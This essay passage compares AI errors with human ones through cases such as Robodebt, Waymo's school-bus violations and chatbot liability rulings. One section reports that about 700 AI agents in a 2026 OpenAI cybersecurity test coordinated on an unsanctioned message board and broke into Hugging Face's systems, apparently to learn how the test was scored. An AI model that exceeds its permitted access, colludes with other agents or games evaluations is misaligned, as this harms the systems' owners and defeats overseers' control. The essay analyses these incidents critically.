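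The obvious solution is to check whether people find the same questions hard, which the substitution test requires anyway. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) at least offers a human figure. The errors of three models on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, and the paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research on other questions, so the real gap may be a little smaller, but only a very large difference between the questions could account for all of it.

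### Humans resemble each other too

Human decision-makers aren't independent of one another. Clerks attend the same training course, read the same newspapers and can share the prejudices of their town. *Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (2023) compared dermatologists with computer models on the same set of cases. In each group, members tended to fail on the same patients more often than chance would predict, and this overlap was greater among the dermatologists. A second dermatologist's opinion may therefore be a weaker check than a patient expects. Whether machines share more errors than the people they replace seems to depend on the job, and finding out requires measuring both.

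They can also say that some human variety is just noise. If half the clerks in an office would approve the widow's form and half would refuse it, her discount depends on which clerk opens the envelope, and it is hard to see that as a virtue. A program treats identical forms identically, and if it is right, everyone benefits. I think consistency amplifies a rule's effects, whether good or bad, so it is welcome when the rule is good but dangerous when the rule is untested.

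The last reply is that one repair can fix every copy of the program. If it misreads scribbled-out ticks in forty councils, one correction stops the error in all forty, while retraining their clerks would take months and some would forget. Hedden and Raghavan add that discrimination should be easier to detect when everyone uses a single program, because the outcomes follow directly from its rankings. Being able to fix every copy at once is a real advantage, but it depends on the owner wanting to make the repair and on the repair working.

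### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme shows how much harm a simple, familiar error can do when it is repeated many times. The scheme compared two databases and did some division, without any machine learning. The government designed it to recover overpaid benefits going back to the financial year 2010–11, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), an overview of the official inquiry.

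Computers had long compared what people told Centrelink, the benefits agency, with their tax records. When the two didn't match, an official examined the case and could ask employers for payslips before deciding whether the person owed anything. Under Robodebt, the agency wrote to people and left them to explain the mismatch. If they didn't, the system could calculate a debt by spreading their annual income evenly over the year. According to Money magazine's *What you need to know about the Robodebt report*, the algorithms weren't new, and the difference was the lack of human oversight.

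Suppose a woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and correctly claims benefits for the other half. Her annual income is $26,000. Averaging that over 26 fortnights makes it look as if she was earning $1,000 a fortnight while telling Centrelink that she earned nothing. Averaging works for people with steady wages but fails for people who move in and out of work, and a benefits agency deals with an unusual number of those.

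An official who had to average the figures and wasn't allowed to ask for payslips would have calculated the same debt. Officials had sometimes averaged incomes before, when they could find nothing better, so the kind of error isn't new and "yes" is the correct answer to the test. But according to figures widely reported at the time, the agency went from about 20,000 of these reviews a year to about 20,000 a week. Under the old system, officials couldn't have made the error so often, because each case took up an official's time and that official might have noticed the payslips.

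The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019 and raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to the commission's findings as reported by Mortgage Business. At 20,000 reviews a year, reaching that many people would have taken about twenty years. The government collected more than $750 million of this from 381,000 people (The New Daily, 2023), or roughly $2,000 each.

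The commissioner, Catherine Holmes, called income averaging "patently unreliable" as a way to determine entitlement without other evidence, in a preface that Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints. The problem was known long before the royal commission. The summary of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme records heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government carried on for almost three more years. One decision then stopped all new debts based on averaged income alone, and another in 2020 reduced all the averaged debts to zero. The government could have corrected the error everywhere at once in 2016.

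### Robotaxis and school buses

American drivers must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, but human drivers often don't. In Austin, Texas, they used to commit more than 10,000 violations a year, according to a Waymo statement in CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. By late January 2026, Waymo's cars had received at least two dozen violations there since the start of the school year, and *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports another nine in Atlanta since May 2025.

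This error isn't new in kind. Waymo said it was confident that its cars were safer around school buses than human drivers, but checking that requires comparing their rates of violations. Two dozen violations in about five months would come to around 45 in a full school year, or roughly one for every 220 by humans at the old level. Waymo's cars therefore did better than people only if they made up more than one in 220 of the vehicles that met a stopped school bus in Austin. Waymo said that its cars handled thousands of such encounters a week nationwide, but without the Austin figure we can't tell whether they did better. Their good record on crashes doesn't answer the question either.

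On the morning of 12 January, a Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an Austin school bus. The car queried a human remote assistant in Michigan about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports the NTSB's finding that six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the bus during that stop. For that incident, "a human would have done the same" is close to a literal description of what happened. The claim should not be extended to the other violations, in which the software may have erred without human involvement.

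Waymo's robotaxis all run the same software, so if it responds wrongly to a certain pattern of lights, every car in the fleet can make the same mistake. A correction can also reach every car, whereas a fine for one motorist in Austin who misunderstands the rule may teach only that motorist. Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished installing such a correction by 17 November 2025, and it filed a formal recall the next month.

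The violations continued. In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the recall had worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the correction, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). The count could be higher after the correction because the cars drove more or because schools watched them more closely, so it doesn't show that the correction made things worse or even that it had no effect. Waymo says it has received no citations since March. But being able to repair every car at once is less useful if the first repair leaves the fault in all of them.

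### Seven hundred agents and one errant employee

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their cybersecurity skills. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored.

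People also break into systems they have no right to enter, sometimes to cheat on a test, so one agent's conduct may well not be a new kind of error. As with Anthropic's misconfigured evaluations, the human in the comparison should be a professional tester with the same briefing rather than an employee who goes too far.

But one human tester who breaks the rules is a poor comparison for 700 copies of a model that do. If one tester in a hundred would join an unauthorised attack, and 1,200 testers decided independently, we would expect about 12 to join, and the chance of 700 joining would be almost zero. When that many join, something must connect their decisions. Copies of one model share their training, and these copies could also talk to each other.

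People can also talk each other into things, so a fairer comparison for the agents might be a large team with a private message board, a shared target and little supervision. Such teams have done things that most of their members would never have done alone. But 1,200 people would differ in upbringing, schooling and fear of prison, and any one of them might report the plan. The agents weren't all alike either, since about 500 did not join, but that could be because each had seen and done different things during the test.

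OpenAI could learn which connection mattered by giving the same agents the same test in a properly sealed environment, once with a message board and once without. If hundreds still tried to break out when they couldn't communicate, the main cause would be what the copies share, and no human team would be closely comparable. If only a few did, the main cause would be the board, and what people know about conspiracies and crowds would be more useful.

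The choice of comparator also affects what to do afterwards. A company that dismisses an employee for an error can give the work to colleagues with different judgement. Replacing the 700 agents with 700 new copies of the same model would change very little. OpenAI would have to change the model, the test or the agents' access, and then check that the change had worked in every copy.

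## Whether someone can explain, answer for and correct the error

Suppose two widows lose the same council discount because they ticked the same box on a form, but a clerk decided one case and a program decided the other. The first widow can ask the clerk for a reason, complain to a manager and perhaps get her money back, and the clerk may read the next form more carefully. When the second widow asks for a reason, the council may have to admit that it doesn't know. In that case she is worse off than the first, even though the two errors are the same under the substitution test.

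### Are human decisions any less opaque?

Many people think an AI system should make important decisions only if it can explain them. In 2018 a UK House of Lords committee called it unacceptable to use AI that could substantially affect someone's life unless the AI could give "a full and satisfactory explanation" of its decisions. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, object that nobody holds people to this standard.

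People can give good reasons for a decision that aren't the reasons they made it. A lender may like a well-dressed applicant within seconds and then cite her income as the reason for approving the loan. A judge may decide what outcome would be fair and then look for a precedent to support it. Judges also try to ignore hostile press coverage, but research suggests that it affects them about as much as it affects jurors.

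Zerilli and colleagues borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining behaviour by what something is physically made of, by how its parts work together, and by what it believes and wants. If we ask why Mary is staying in on Saturday night, it is enough to hear that she is saving for a house, and an account of her neurons wouldn't help. Since we accept this last kind of explanation from people, they argue, we should accept something like it from AI. For example, an insurer's program could show a driver that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if she had done no more than 10 per cent of her driving at night. She would learn little about how the program works, but she would know what counted against her and what she could change.

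They support a legal right to explanations. They think the standard should rise with the stakes, whether a person or an AI is deciding. They answer the objection that one program can rule on millions of people by saying that a supreme court can too. They allow one exception, which is that if AI could become much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, stricter rules would probably be justified to make sure that it did.

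Hill (2024), in *Against the double standard argument in AI ethics*, sets out their argument roughly like this:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to worry that opaque AI should be more transparent.
3. So it is a mistake to worry about that.

Hill disputes only the second premise. People's decisions also come from hidden processes, but he thinks those processes are much the same in everyone, change slowly and are fairly safe. AI systems vary widely, change quickly and may go wrong in ways that no person would. An auditor knows how clerks tend to be prejudiced, but a program may develop a form of prejudice that nobody has thought to look for. Hill concludes that asking more of the program is not a double standard, because we would ask as much of people whose minds were equally unfamiliar.

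Hill exaggerates how uniform people are. When ten people grouped shapes in the study described earlier, some pairs agreed far more than others. Language models from different companies also often share their mistakes. But his argument still works if he claims only that we understand human errors better than AI errors, and the scribbled-out tick is a decent example of that.

Transparency is less clearly the right protection. Hill himself warns that a plausible explanation can disguise a dangerous process, so a program that gave reasons as good as a clerk's would not reassure him. He would need to look inside the program or test it extensively. A council could discover the problem with scribbles by running thousands of messy forms through its program, without learning how the program works.

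### When a machine should have to explain more

Günther and Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a higher standard in two situations. One is when the details of a design explain a failure. Their example is the Boeing 737 Max that crashed as Lion Air Flight 610 in 2018, killing 189 people. A faulty sensor indicated that the nose was too high, so an automatic system pushed it down. In Dennett's terms, the system "believed" that the plane was climbing too steeply and acted sensibly on that belief. This explanation is accurate but doesn't help an engineer, who needs to know that the system relied on a single sensor.

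Engineers can examine and change a machine's design far more easily than they can a brain. Günther and Kasirzadeh conclude that we are more responsible for what our machines do than for what other people do, and that by default we should demand more of the machines. They accept that other considerations can override this default, for instance if it would keep a powerful but opaque system out of a field it could transform.

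Zerilli and colleagues could fairly reply that different people need different explanations. A rejected loan applicant wants reasons, while a crash investigator wants the wiring diagram, and would want the pilot's medical records if the pilot had a stroke. Still, investigators can usually get much more detail from a machine than from a pilot. It would be odd not to ask for that detail just because a pilot couldn't supply it.

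In the other situation, nobody can put the system's reasons into words. An image-recognition network may rely on a combination of pixel values that matches no edge, colour or shape we have a name for. Software can produce an approximate explanation in ordinary language, but nobody can be sure that it accurately describes what the network did. Günther and Kasirzadeh think we then have to fall back on explaining the system's design.

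A list of a network's connections gives engineers something to work with, but it would be useless to someone who wants to know why she can't have a loan. If a system can't produce a reason she can use, perhaps the bank shouldn't use it for loans, although it may be fine for sorting holiday photographs.

Language models complicate this because they write out reasons in ordinary words. Anthropic could read in Claude Opus 4.7's written reasoning that the model had concluded it was inside a real company's system. An investigator would rarely have such a record of what a human tester was thinking. But the written reasoning may not have produced the behaviour, just as the lender's talk of income may have had little to do with the loan.

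### What a decision-maker owes the person affected

Another argument for a higher standard is that anyone who makes an important decision about you owes you due consideration, which means weighing the facts that matter in your case and ignoring those that don't. A parole officer who simply follows a black-box score can't do this, because even if the score is accurate, he doesn't know which facts about the prisoner it reflects. An officer who reads the file and talks to the prisoner may well have given her case due consideration, even if he can't say afterwards what decided it. The argument therefore doesn't require people to be transparent.

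This avoids the reply that humans are opaque too, because someone can consider your case properly without being able to describe how. But it also counts against some human decisions, since a clerk who refuses every "yes" without reading further gives the widow no more consideration than the program does. The council could also say that it did the considering in advance, by deciding which facts the program should use and checking that it used them properly. That is a good answer for a simple program but a poor one for a black box, because the council can't be sure which facts a black box is using.

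### The doctor's hunch

In *Relative explainability and double standards in medical decision-making*, Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) ask whether medical AI should have to meet higher standards than doctors. Critics call demands for explainability ad hoc because doctors' decisions are often opaque too, as Da Silva (2023) notes in *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence*.

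Suppose an experienced doctor is about to send home a patient with a mild fever. She feels something is badly wrong but can't say what, so she orders a blood test and finds sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A program with an equally good record raises the same alarm about a similar patient, also without giving a reason.

If we follow Zerilli and colleagues, we should treat the two alarms alike. That seems right when the response is a blood test, which is cheap and will soon show whether there was anything to worry about, though neither alarm would justify an amputation.

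Hill is concerned about what the program may have learned. For example, it may have learned that patients X-rayed on the portable machine tend to be very ill, since they can't get out of bed. It would then do well in this hospital but badly in one that uses the portable machine for everybody. The doctor's hunch might also depend on something irrelevant, but she would probably notice that every patient in the new hospital had been X-rayed on the same machine. This is a good reason to test the program again before moving it, but it doesn't justify ignoring its alarm tonight.

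Günther and Kasirzadeh's first argument helps with the X-ray problem, because engineers can change the program's inputs one at a time and see which of them set off the alarm, which nobody can do with the doctor. The hospital should ask for such an analysis before it buys the program, but delaying a blood test until the analysis was finished would be reckless. Their second argument gives little reason not to act on the alarm. Even if the program relied on a pattern that nobody could name, its record would still be a reason to order the test.

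The doctor gave her patient due consideration by examining her, which a colleague who merely passed on the program's alarm would not have done. But a patient with sepsis cares much more about getting the right test than about how carefully someone considered her case. The argument from due consideration is stronger for parole, where a fair hearing is part of what the prisoner wants.

Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, describes a neuroradiologist who supports a diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease by pointing to plaques on a brain scan and citing her training and record of accuracy. Peters thinks these are arguably strong reasons, and that AI with explanation software could in principle offer the same sort of justification. The doctor with the hunch also has training and a record, but she cannot point to anything like the plaques. If we trust her anyway, it is mostly because of her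 record, and a program can have a record too. The hospital should count both the doctor's and the program's false alarms, though, because doctors tend to remember the hunches that came true.

### Who answers for the error

Even a full explanation doesn't settle who is responsible. Some philosophers argue that autonomous systems create *responsibility gaps*, meaning harms that nobody is to blame for. We normally blame people only for what they could have foreseen or controlled. The makers of a system that learns can't foresee everything it will do, its operators don't control each decision, and it makes little sense to blame the system itself.

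The usual reply is that whoever deploys the system answers for its mistakes, because they chose to use it, benefit from it, and could have tested it or had someone monitor it. They need not have foreseen the particular mistake, since they knew the system would make some. Employers already answer for many staff mistakes that no employer could have predicted.

This reply is more convincing about compensation than about blame. A council can repay the widow even if nobody behaved badly, and a company can insure itself against losses from AI errors, which PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) discusses. But if the council tested its program carefully and it still went wrong, it seems unfair to blame anyone. It seems equally unfair to blame a careful doctor who prescribes a drug to a patient with an unknown allergy, so a harm that is nobody's fault is not new in itself.

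We can use the substitution test to look for a new gap in blame, where a human in the program's place would have been to blame and now nobody is. Suppose a clerk refuses claims from foreigners out of spite. A program trained on the clerk's decisions may refuse the same people without spite and without anybody intending it. Somebody should have checked the training data, but failing to check is a lesser wrong than spite, so there is less blame even though the claimants are no better off.

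The software tester James Bach raises a related problem in *Thinking Critically About AI* (2026, with comments dating from 2023). He admits that people are unreliable too, but we can reason with them, educate them, sue them or imprison them, and they behave responsibly partly to avoid trouble. None of this, he argues, works on a bot. Zerilli and colleagues had already answered a similar objection by saying that machines don't need such incentives, because nothing can tempt them to behave badly.

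That reply was more convincing in 2019. Developers now train many models by rewarding success, and METR judged that the agents that broke into Hugging Face were mainly trying to find out how their test was scored. A fine would mean nothing to those agents, but the company that trained them could respond to it by changing what it rewards.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known ruling on a company's responsibility for its chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. It replied that people who had already travelled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket being issued. Moffatt bought flights from Vancouver to Toronto and back, and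 applied for the reduction within a week.

The chatbot was wrong. Its answer linked to a page saying that Air Canada did not give the reduction after a trip, and the airline refused to pay. It told the tribunal that Moffatt could have found the correct information on that page. It also argued that it was not liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot.

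According to the decision, Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information given by its agents, whether human staff or a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". If the tribunal had accepted the argument, Air Canada would not have been liable for what its call centre staff told customers either.

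The tribunal held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website, that the airline was responsible for everything there, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that Moffatt had reasonably relied on its answer. This was negligent misrepresentation, an old kind of claim that would have applied equally to an employee's wrong answer. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, made up of C$650.88 in damages, C$36.14 in interest and C$125 in fees.

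The damages appear to be $20 too low. The tickets cost $794.98 and $845.38, a total of $1,640.36, but the decision gives $1,630.36. It also gives the total of a reduced fare of $380, charges of $62.12 and tax of $22.11 as $474.23, when they come to $464.23. With both sums corrected, Moffatt should have received $670.88. We don't know how these errors happened, but anyone can find and correct them because the decision lists the figures. This supports Muralidharan and Savulescu's view that people who want to challenge a decision need a justification for it more than transparency about how the decision-maker reached it.

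The case is a fairly weak precedent for AI. Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it was using, and McMillan's *A Word of Caution* points out that it may not have involved AI. If an employee typed the wrong answer into a script, the error was human. Barry Sookman (2024), a technology lawyer, sees the ruling as a small extension of older law on pre-programmed tools. National Magazine remarks that a small-claims court probably won't set the rules on AI and corporate liability.

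### Later rulings

On 28 May 2026, a regional court in Munich held Google directly liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. One summary had linked a publisher to subscription scams. Vetrugno explains in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* that German law had held operators of ordinary search engines liable only after someone told them about a clear violation. The Munich court found that an AI summary is different because it makes claims that appear on none of the pages it cites.

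That also affects whom the victim can sue. If Google were not responsible, the publisher would have nobody to sue, because the websites Google cited had never made the false claims. Financial Express' *Google held liable for AI Mode’s incorrect* reports that the court called this a "protection gap". This is the closest these cases come to a responsibility gap, and the court closed it by treating the summary as Google's own statement. But the ruling was only a temporary injunction, and Google said it would appeal, according to Security Management. In a similar case from Hamm, the losing side can take the question to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

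A Chinese court reached a different result. In June 2025, a user named Liang asked a chatbot about a university, and it invented a campus. When Liang objected, it promised to pay him 100,000 yuan ($14,400, according to Sixth Tone) if it was wrong and suggested that he sue at the Hangzhou Internet Court. He sued there for 9,999 yuan, and the court dismissed the claim in January 2026. According to City News Service, the court said that AI "lacks the capacity for civil rights" and so can't make a binding offer. The law firm Gowling WLG reports that Chinese courts now hold providers liable for such errors only if the providers were at fault.

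The tribunal in British Columbia and the court in Hangzhou agree that a chatbot is not a legal person. From this, the tribunal concluded that Air Canada was responsible for what its chatbot told Moffatt, while the court concluded that the chatbot's promise to Liang bound nobody. The circumstances explain some of the difference. Air Canada's chatbot was describing the airline's own fares to a customer, whereas Liang's was describing a university that its company did not run, and few people would take a chatbot's offer of 100,000 yuan at face value. Still, a human agent with authority to settle complaints might have bound the company by making the same promise, so replacing the chatbot with a human could change the outcome.

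American libel law creates a harder problem, because a public figure has to prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. A newspaper reporter can know that a story is false, but it is hard to say what would count as knowing for a chatbot. The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over statements by its AI tools, and in July 2026 Google failed to have the case dismissed (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026). *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) discusses an unusual theory for proving malice, which relies on chatbot output that allegedly incriminated the chatbot's maker. That would be weak evidence, because the lawsuit also alleges that the chatbot makes things up. It would make more sense to ask what Google's employees knew and what they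 did after Starbuck complained.

### Retraining people and repairing programs

Compensating the victim and correcting the system are separate tasks. On 8 February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot. Moffatt waited another year for an order requiring the airline to pay him.

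Whether people or programs are quicker to correct depends partly on how soon somebody notices the error. Suppose a misunderstanding about weekend visitors causes ten wrongful refusals a day, whether clerks or a program handle the claims. The council can repair the program in two days, but retraining all the clerks takes 60 days, during which daily errors fall steadily to zero.

| | Days before anyone notices | Wrongful refusals before the correction is complete |
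|---|---|---|
| Clerks | 10 | 100 + 300 = 400 |
| Program, if staff read complaints promptly | 10 | 10 × (10 + 2) = 120 |
| Program, if complaints pile up unread | 50 | 10 × (50 + 2) = 520 |

With these invented figures, the program does better as long as somebody notices the error within 38 days. A council that uses the program to spend less on complaints staff may lose the benefit of the faster repair.

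A repair to an ordinary program is also easier to check. The council can run last year's forms through the new version, confirm that only the intended decisions have changed, and write to everyone the old version wrongly refused. Clerks could not redo a year's work, and even if they could, they would probably not decide every case the same way.

Language models are harder to repair reliably. Their developers usually can't find a single faulty line and change it, so they add an instruction, a filter or more training. The error may come back when somebody words the question differently, or the change may cause errors in answers that used to be right. Passing a few hundred tests would not rule out either problem.

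People have an advantage when the correction involves a principle. A clerk who is told that weekend visits don't count because the son has a home elsewhere can probably work out what to do about a nurse who stays overnight. A software patch for weekend visitors may not cover the nurse. A language model can often apply such an explanation too, but the explanation usually won't carry over to a new conversation unless somebody has added it to the model's instructions or memory.

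If an update caused the error, the quickest solution is to roll the program back to the previous version, which can't be done with a person. The council gets back a version whose behaviour it already knows, along with any faults the update had fixed. Rolling back does not correct an error that was there from the start.

Sanctions and dismissal are slower, since a fair employer has to investigate first. They make sense when someone keeps ignoring instructions, and may deter colleagues tempted to do the same. But if the form caused the mistake, as Reason would suspect, the next clerk will make it too.

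Sometimes correction also requires a person to speak for the company. PYMNTS reports that in April 2025, a support bot for the coding tool Cursor invented a company policy, and one of the founders publicly corrected it. Fixing the bot would have stopped it from repeating the claim, but customers who had already read the claim needed to hear from someone they could believe.

Withdrawing a program stops its errors at once and is the safest choice when nobody understands the fault, but somebody has to take over the work. If the council has dismissed its clerks, it has to choose between keeping a program that wrongly refuses some widows and having nobody to process their claims.

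## How the comparison biases the person making it

An official who runs the substitution test on the widow's refusal has to think about how clerks make mistakes. That alone can make the program's mistake look less serious, even though she has learned nothing new about the program. Other habits of mind make it look worse, and people who want a particular verdict can exploit both effects.

### Which decision-maker comes to mind first

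Florian Stoeckel, Ben Lyons, Adrienn Ujhelyi and Monika Kovács surveyed about 11,000 people in Austria, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland, Spain and the United Kingdom about public-sector hiring. Respondents rated how likely they were to face discrimination from an AI system and from human recruiters. A random half rated the AI first, and the others rated the recruiters first. The University of Exeter's *Drawing attention to the limitations of human decision making* reports that people who rated the recruiters first worried less about the AI. People who rated the AI first worried more about the recruiters, according to the university's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers*.

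Both shifts favour the AI, which is easier to see with some invented scores on a ten-point scale of worry:

| | Worry about AI | Worry about recruiters | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answers only, from separate groups | 6.0 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Recruiters first, then AI | 5.6 | 5.0 | 0.6 |
| AI first, then recruiters | 6.0 | 5.3 | 0.7 |

Averaging the two orders gives a gap of 0.65, so switching the order doesn't cancel the bias. To avoid the bias, we have to compare one group's first answers with the other's.

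The university gives the direction of the two shifts but not their size, and they could be small. With about 5,500 people in each group, the survey had an 80 per cent chance of detecting a shift of about one-twentieth of a standard deviation (2.8 × √(2/5,500)). Few people would notice a change that small in their own opinions. The respondents were members of the public thinking about hiring in general, so an investigator with a case file might be harder to sway.

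A change of opinion isn't necessarily a mistake. Someone who rates an AI system in isolation may be unknowingly expecting it to be perfectly fair, and thinking about real recruiters could correct that. The survey measured worry, so we can't use it to determine which rating is closer to the truth. We need experiments that measure bias in actual hiring decisions.

Still, nobody in the survey learned anything about a particular AI system between the two questions. Stoeckel warns that an AI system can come to look more acceptable even if nobody has shown that it is fair, and even if it is still biased. He thinks people fall back on general assumptions about computers. *Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026), a set of studies from University College Dublin, suggests what those assumptions are. In two of the studies, participants consistently saw AI as driven by reason and humans as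 driven by emotion. Anyone who believes this will tend to credit AI with whatever fairness people seem to lack, even when the program was trained on a spiteful clerk's decisions and doesn't deserve that credit.

### Less outrage at a machine

*Algorithmic discrimination causes less moral outrage than human discrimination* (Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, 2023) reports eight studies on sexism in hiring, one of them with technology workers. Even when participants knew that a decision had discriminated against women, they were less outraged if an algorithm had made it than if a person had. They were also less inclined to hold the company responsible or to find it legally liable. The main reason seems to be that people don't think an algorithm has a prejudiced motive.

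That is a sensible reason to blame the algorithm less, but a poor reason to go easier on the company that chose it. An evaluator who applies the substitution test, finds that a human would have done the same, and isn't very angry may wrongly conclude that nothing needs to be done.

The effect may not extend to public bodies. *Algorithmic discrimination in public service provision*, a preregistered experiment with 2,483 people in the Netherlands, found that participants did not hold public organisations to a lower standard when an algorithm discriminated. Perhaps people hold a council responsible for whatever software it uses, but see a company as the customer of a software firm. The two sets of studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

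People's reactions also depend on how the algorithm seems to work. *Like Human, Like Algorithm* (Sarial-Abi, 2026) reports four experiments and an analysis of existing data in which members of legally protected groups responded more negatively to an algorithm if it seemed to sort people into social categories as humans do. This fits the explanation based on motive, since such an algorithm seems more like a prejudiced person. Two honest descriptions of the same error could therefore provoke different amounts of anger. "The model gave some applicants lower scores" sounds like a technical fault, while "the model marks down applicants it takes to be women" sounds like sexism.

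In court, people seem to be harder on AI than on human judges. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) starts from the finding that people see decisions by machines as less fair than decisions by human judges, and reports experiments with 7,651 participants on sentencing, bail and arbitration. This doesn't contradict Bigman and colleagues, because someone can dislike being judged by a machine and still be less angry at it than at a human for discriminating. Together, the findings mean that we can't correct for bias by assuming that people are always too lenient towards AI, or always too harsh.

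### Imagining what a human would have done

When no data on human errors exist, evaluators often apply the test by imagining themselves in the job. *The human black-box* (Bonezzi, Ostinelli and Melzner, 2022) gives a reason to distrust this. Participants rated how well they understood the way a human or an algorithm makes a certain kind of decision, such as assessing a job candidate. They then explained the process and rated their understanding again. Their ratings fell more when the decision-maker was human, so they had overestimated their understanding of humans more than of algorithms. Bonezzi and colleagues think this is partly because we project our idea of how we would decide onto other people.

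The bias mostly pushes the answer towards "no". An official who looks at the scribbled-out tick for a full minute, already knowing what the applicant meant, will find it hard to believe that any clerk could misread it. She is imagining herself on a good day, but she should be comparing the AI with a clerk who has sixty more forms to get through. People are also bad at predicting which mistakes others will make. The answers to the question about the stew and the stove, for example, would have surprised most of us.

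The same illusion can produce a false "yes". If the official wants to excuse the program, she can easily make up a story about a tired or distracted clerk, and the story will feel like knowledge. She could use the experiment's method and write down, step by step, how a clerk would have reached the wrong answer. If she can't fill in the steps, she should watch clerks do the work.

### After seeing the AI fail

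*Algorithm aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) provides the best-known evidence of bias against machines. In several of its experiments, participants used business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. A statistical model did the same task more accurately. Participants then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's next predictions or a human's. Those who had seen the model make predictions, including mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it do better than the human.

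Later research suggests that aversion to algorithms depends on seeing them make mistakes. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) found that ordinary people followed advice more closely when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. In *Watch Me Improve*, an experiment by Berger, Adam and colleagues (2021), people relied equally on unfamiliar human and algorithmic advisers. A difference appeared only once they had become familiar with advisers that made errors, and it went away if the adviser visibly learned from those errors. Reviews of this research still disagree about how strong the aversion is and whether it appears at all in some settings. Much of the research concerns simple forecasting tools, and people may treat a chatbot that apologises quite differently.

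This is a serious problem for the test, because people usually run it after an AI has failed. The evaluator has seen the program refuse the widow, but the clerk in the comparison is imaginary and hasn't refused anyone. Only the AI is in the position in which Dietvorst's model lost its supporters. The advantage is reversed when the test starts from a decision that people make badly, because the evaluator then compares a list of human failures with a program that hasn't had a chance to fail.

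After an accident, distrust of the failed machine biases people against the AI, while thinking about human failings biases them in its favour. The two biases probably don't cancel out.

### People who want a particular answer

A developer whose product has discriminated against someone can truthfully point out that human recruiters discriminate too. Stoeckel sees a risk that people who want the public to accept AI will talk about human failings instead of showing that their system works fairly. His survey suggests this might work.

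Elisabeth Kelan of King's College London found something similar among people discussing AI in hiring. According to the university's *Study finds fairness concerns in AI hiring are often reframed as risks*, they presented AI as a way to expose or reduce the biases of human recruiters. When they admitted that AI had its own risks, they tended to treat discrimination as a legal, reputational or managerial risk that the organisation could control. Adoption went ahead on either view. If no result of a comparison would lead a company to drop the system, the comparison plays no part in the decision to use it.

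Developers can also compare their system with a human who is easy to outperform. A drunk driver would be a blatant example. Waymo's comparison is subtler because its attentive driver takes over only when the child appears.

Critics can do the opposite and compare the AI with someone who never makes mistakes. A critic might say "a human would have rung the widow" when, at many councils, only the best clerk on a quiet day would have done so. The critic may be right that somebody *should* have rung her, but that is an argument about what the council owes its applicants, and it applies to the council's clerks as well.

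Asking for error rates is a good response to both developers and critics. A developer should be able to give the system's rate without mentioning humans, and a critic should be able to say how often real people in that job avoid the error. If the critic says "always", it is reasonable to ask for evidence.

A developer can still bring up human failings honestly. If clerks refuse many more valid claims than the program does, rejecting the program hurts the people it would have helped, and someone should say so. The developer just has to provide the rate at which each refuses valid claims.

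### Rules for a fairer comparison

The evaluator should choose the comparator and the threshold before seeing any results. Suppose she can choose among five comparators afterwards, and each has a 5 per cent chance of making the program look better than it is by luck. If those chances are independent, there is a 23 per cent chance (1 − 0.95⁵) that at least one will. The chance is lower if the comparisons overlap, as they usually would, but deliberately choosing the most flattering one biases the result more than luck does.

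Two thresholds work best, one for the program alone and one relative to people. For example, a council could require its program to refuse no more than 2 per cent of valid claims, and no larger a share than its clerks do. If the clerks refuse 8 per cent and the program 6 per cent, the program meets the second requirement but not the first. The council might still use the program, since 6 per cent is better than 8, but would have to keep working on it and couldn't call it good.

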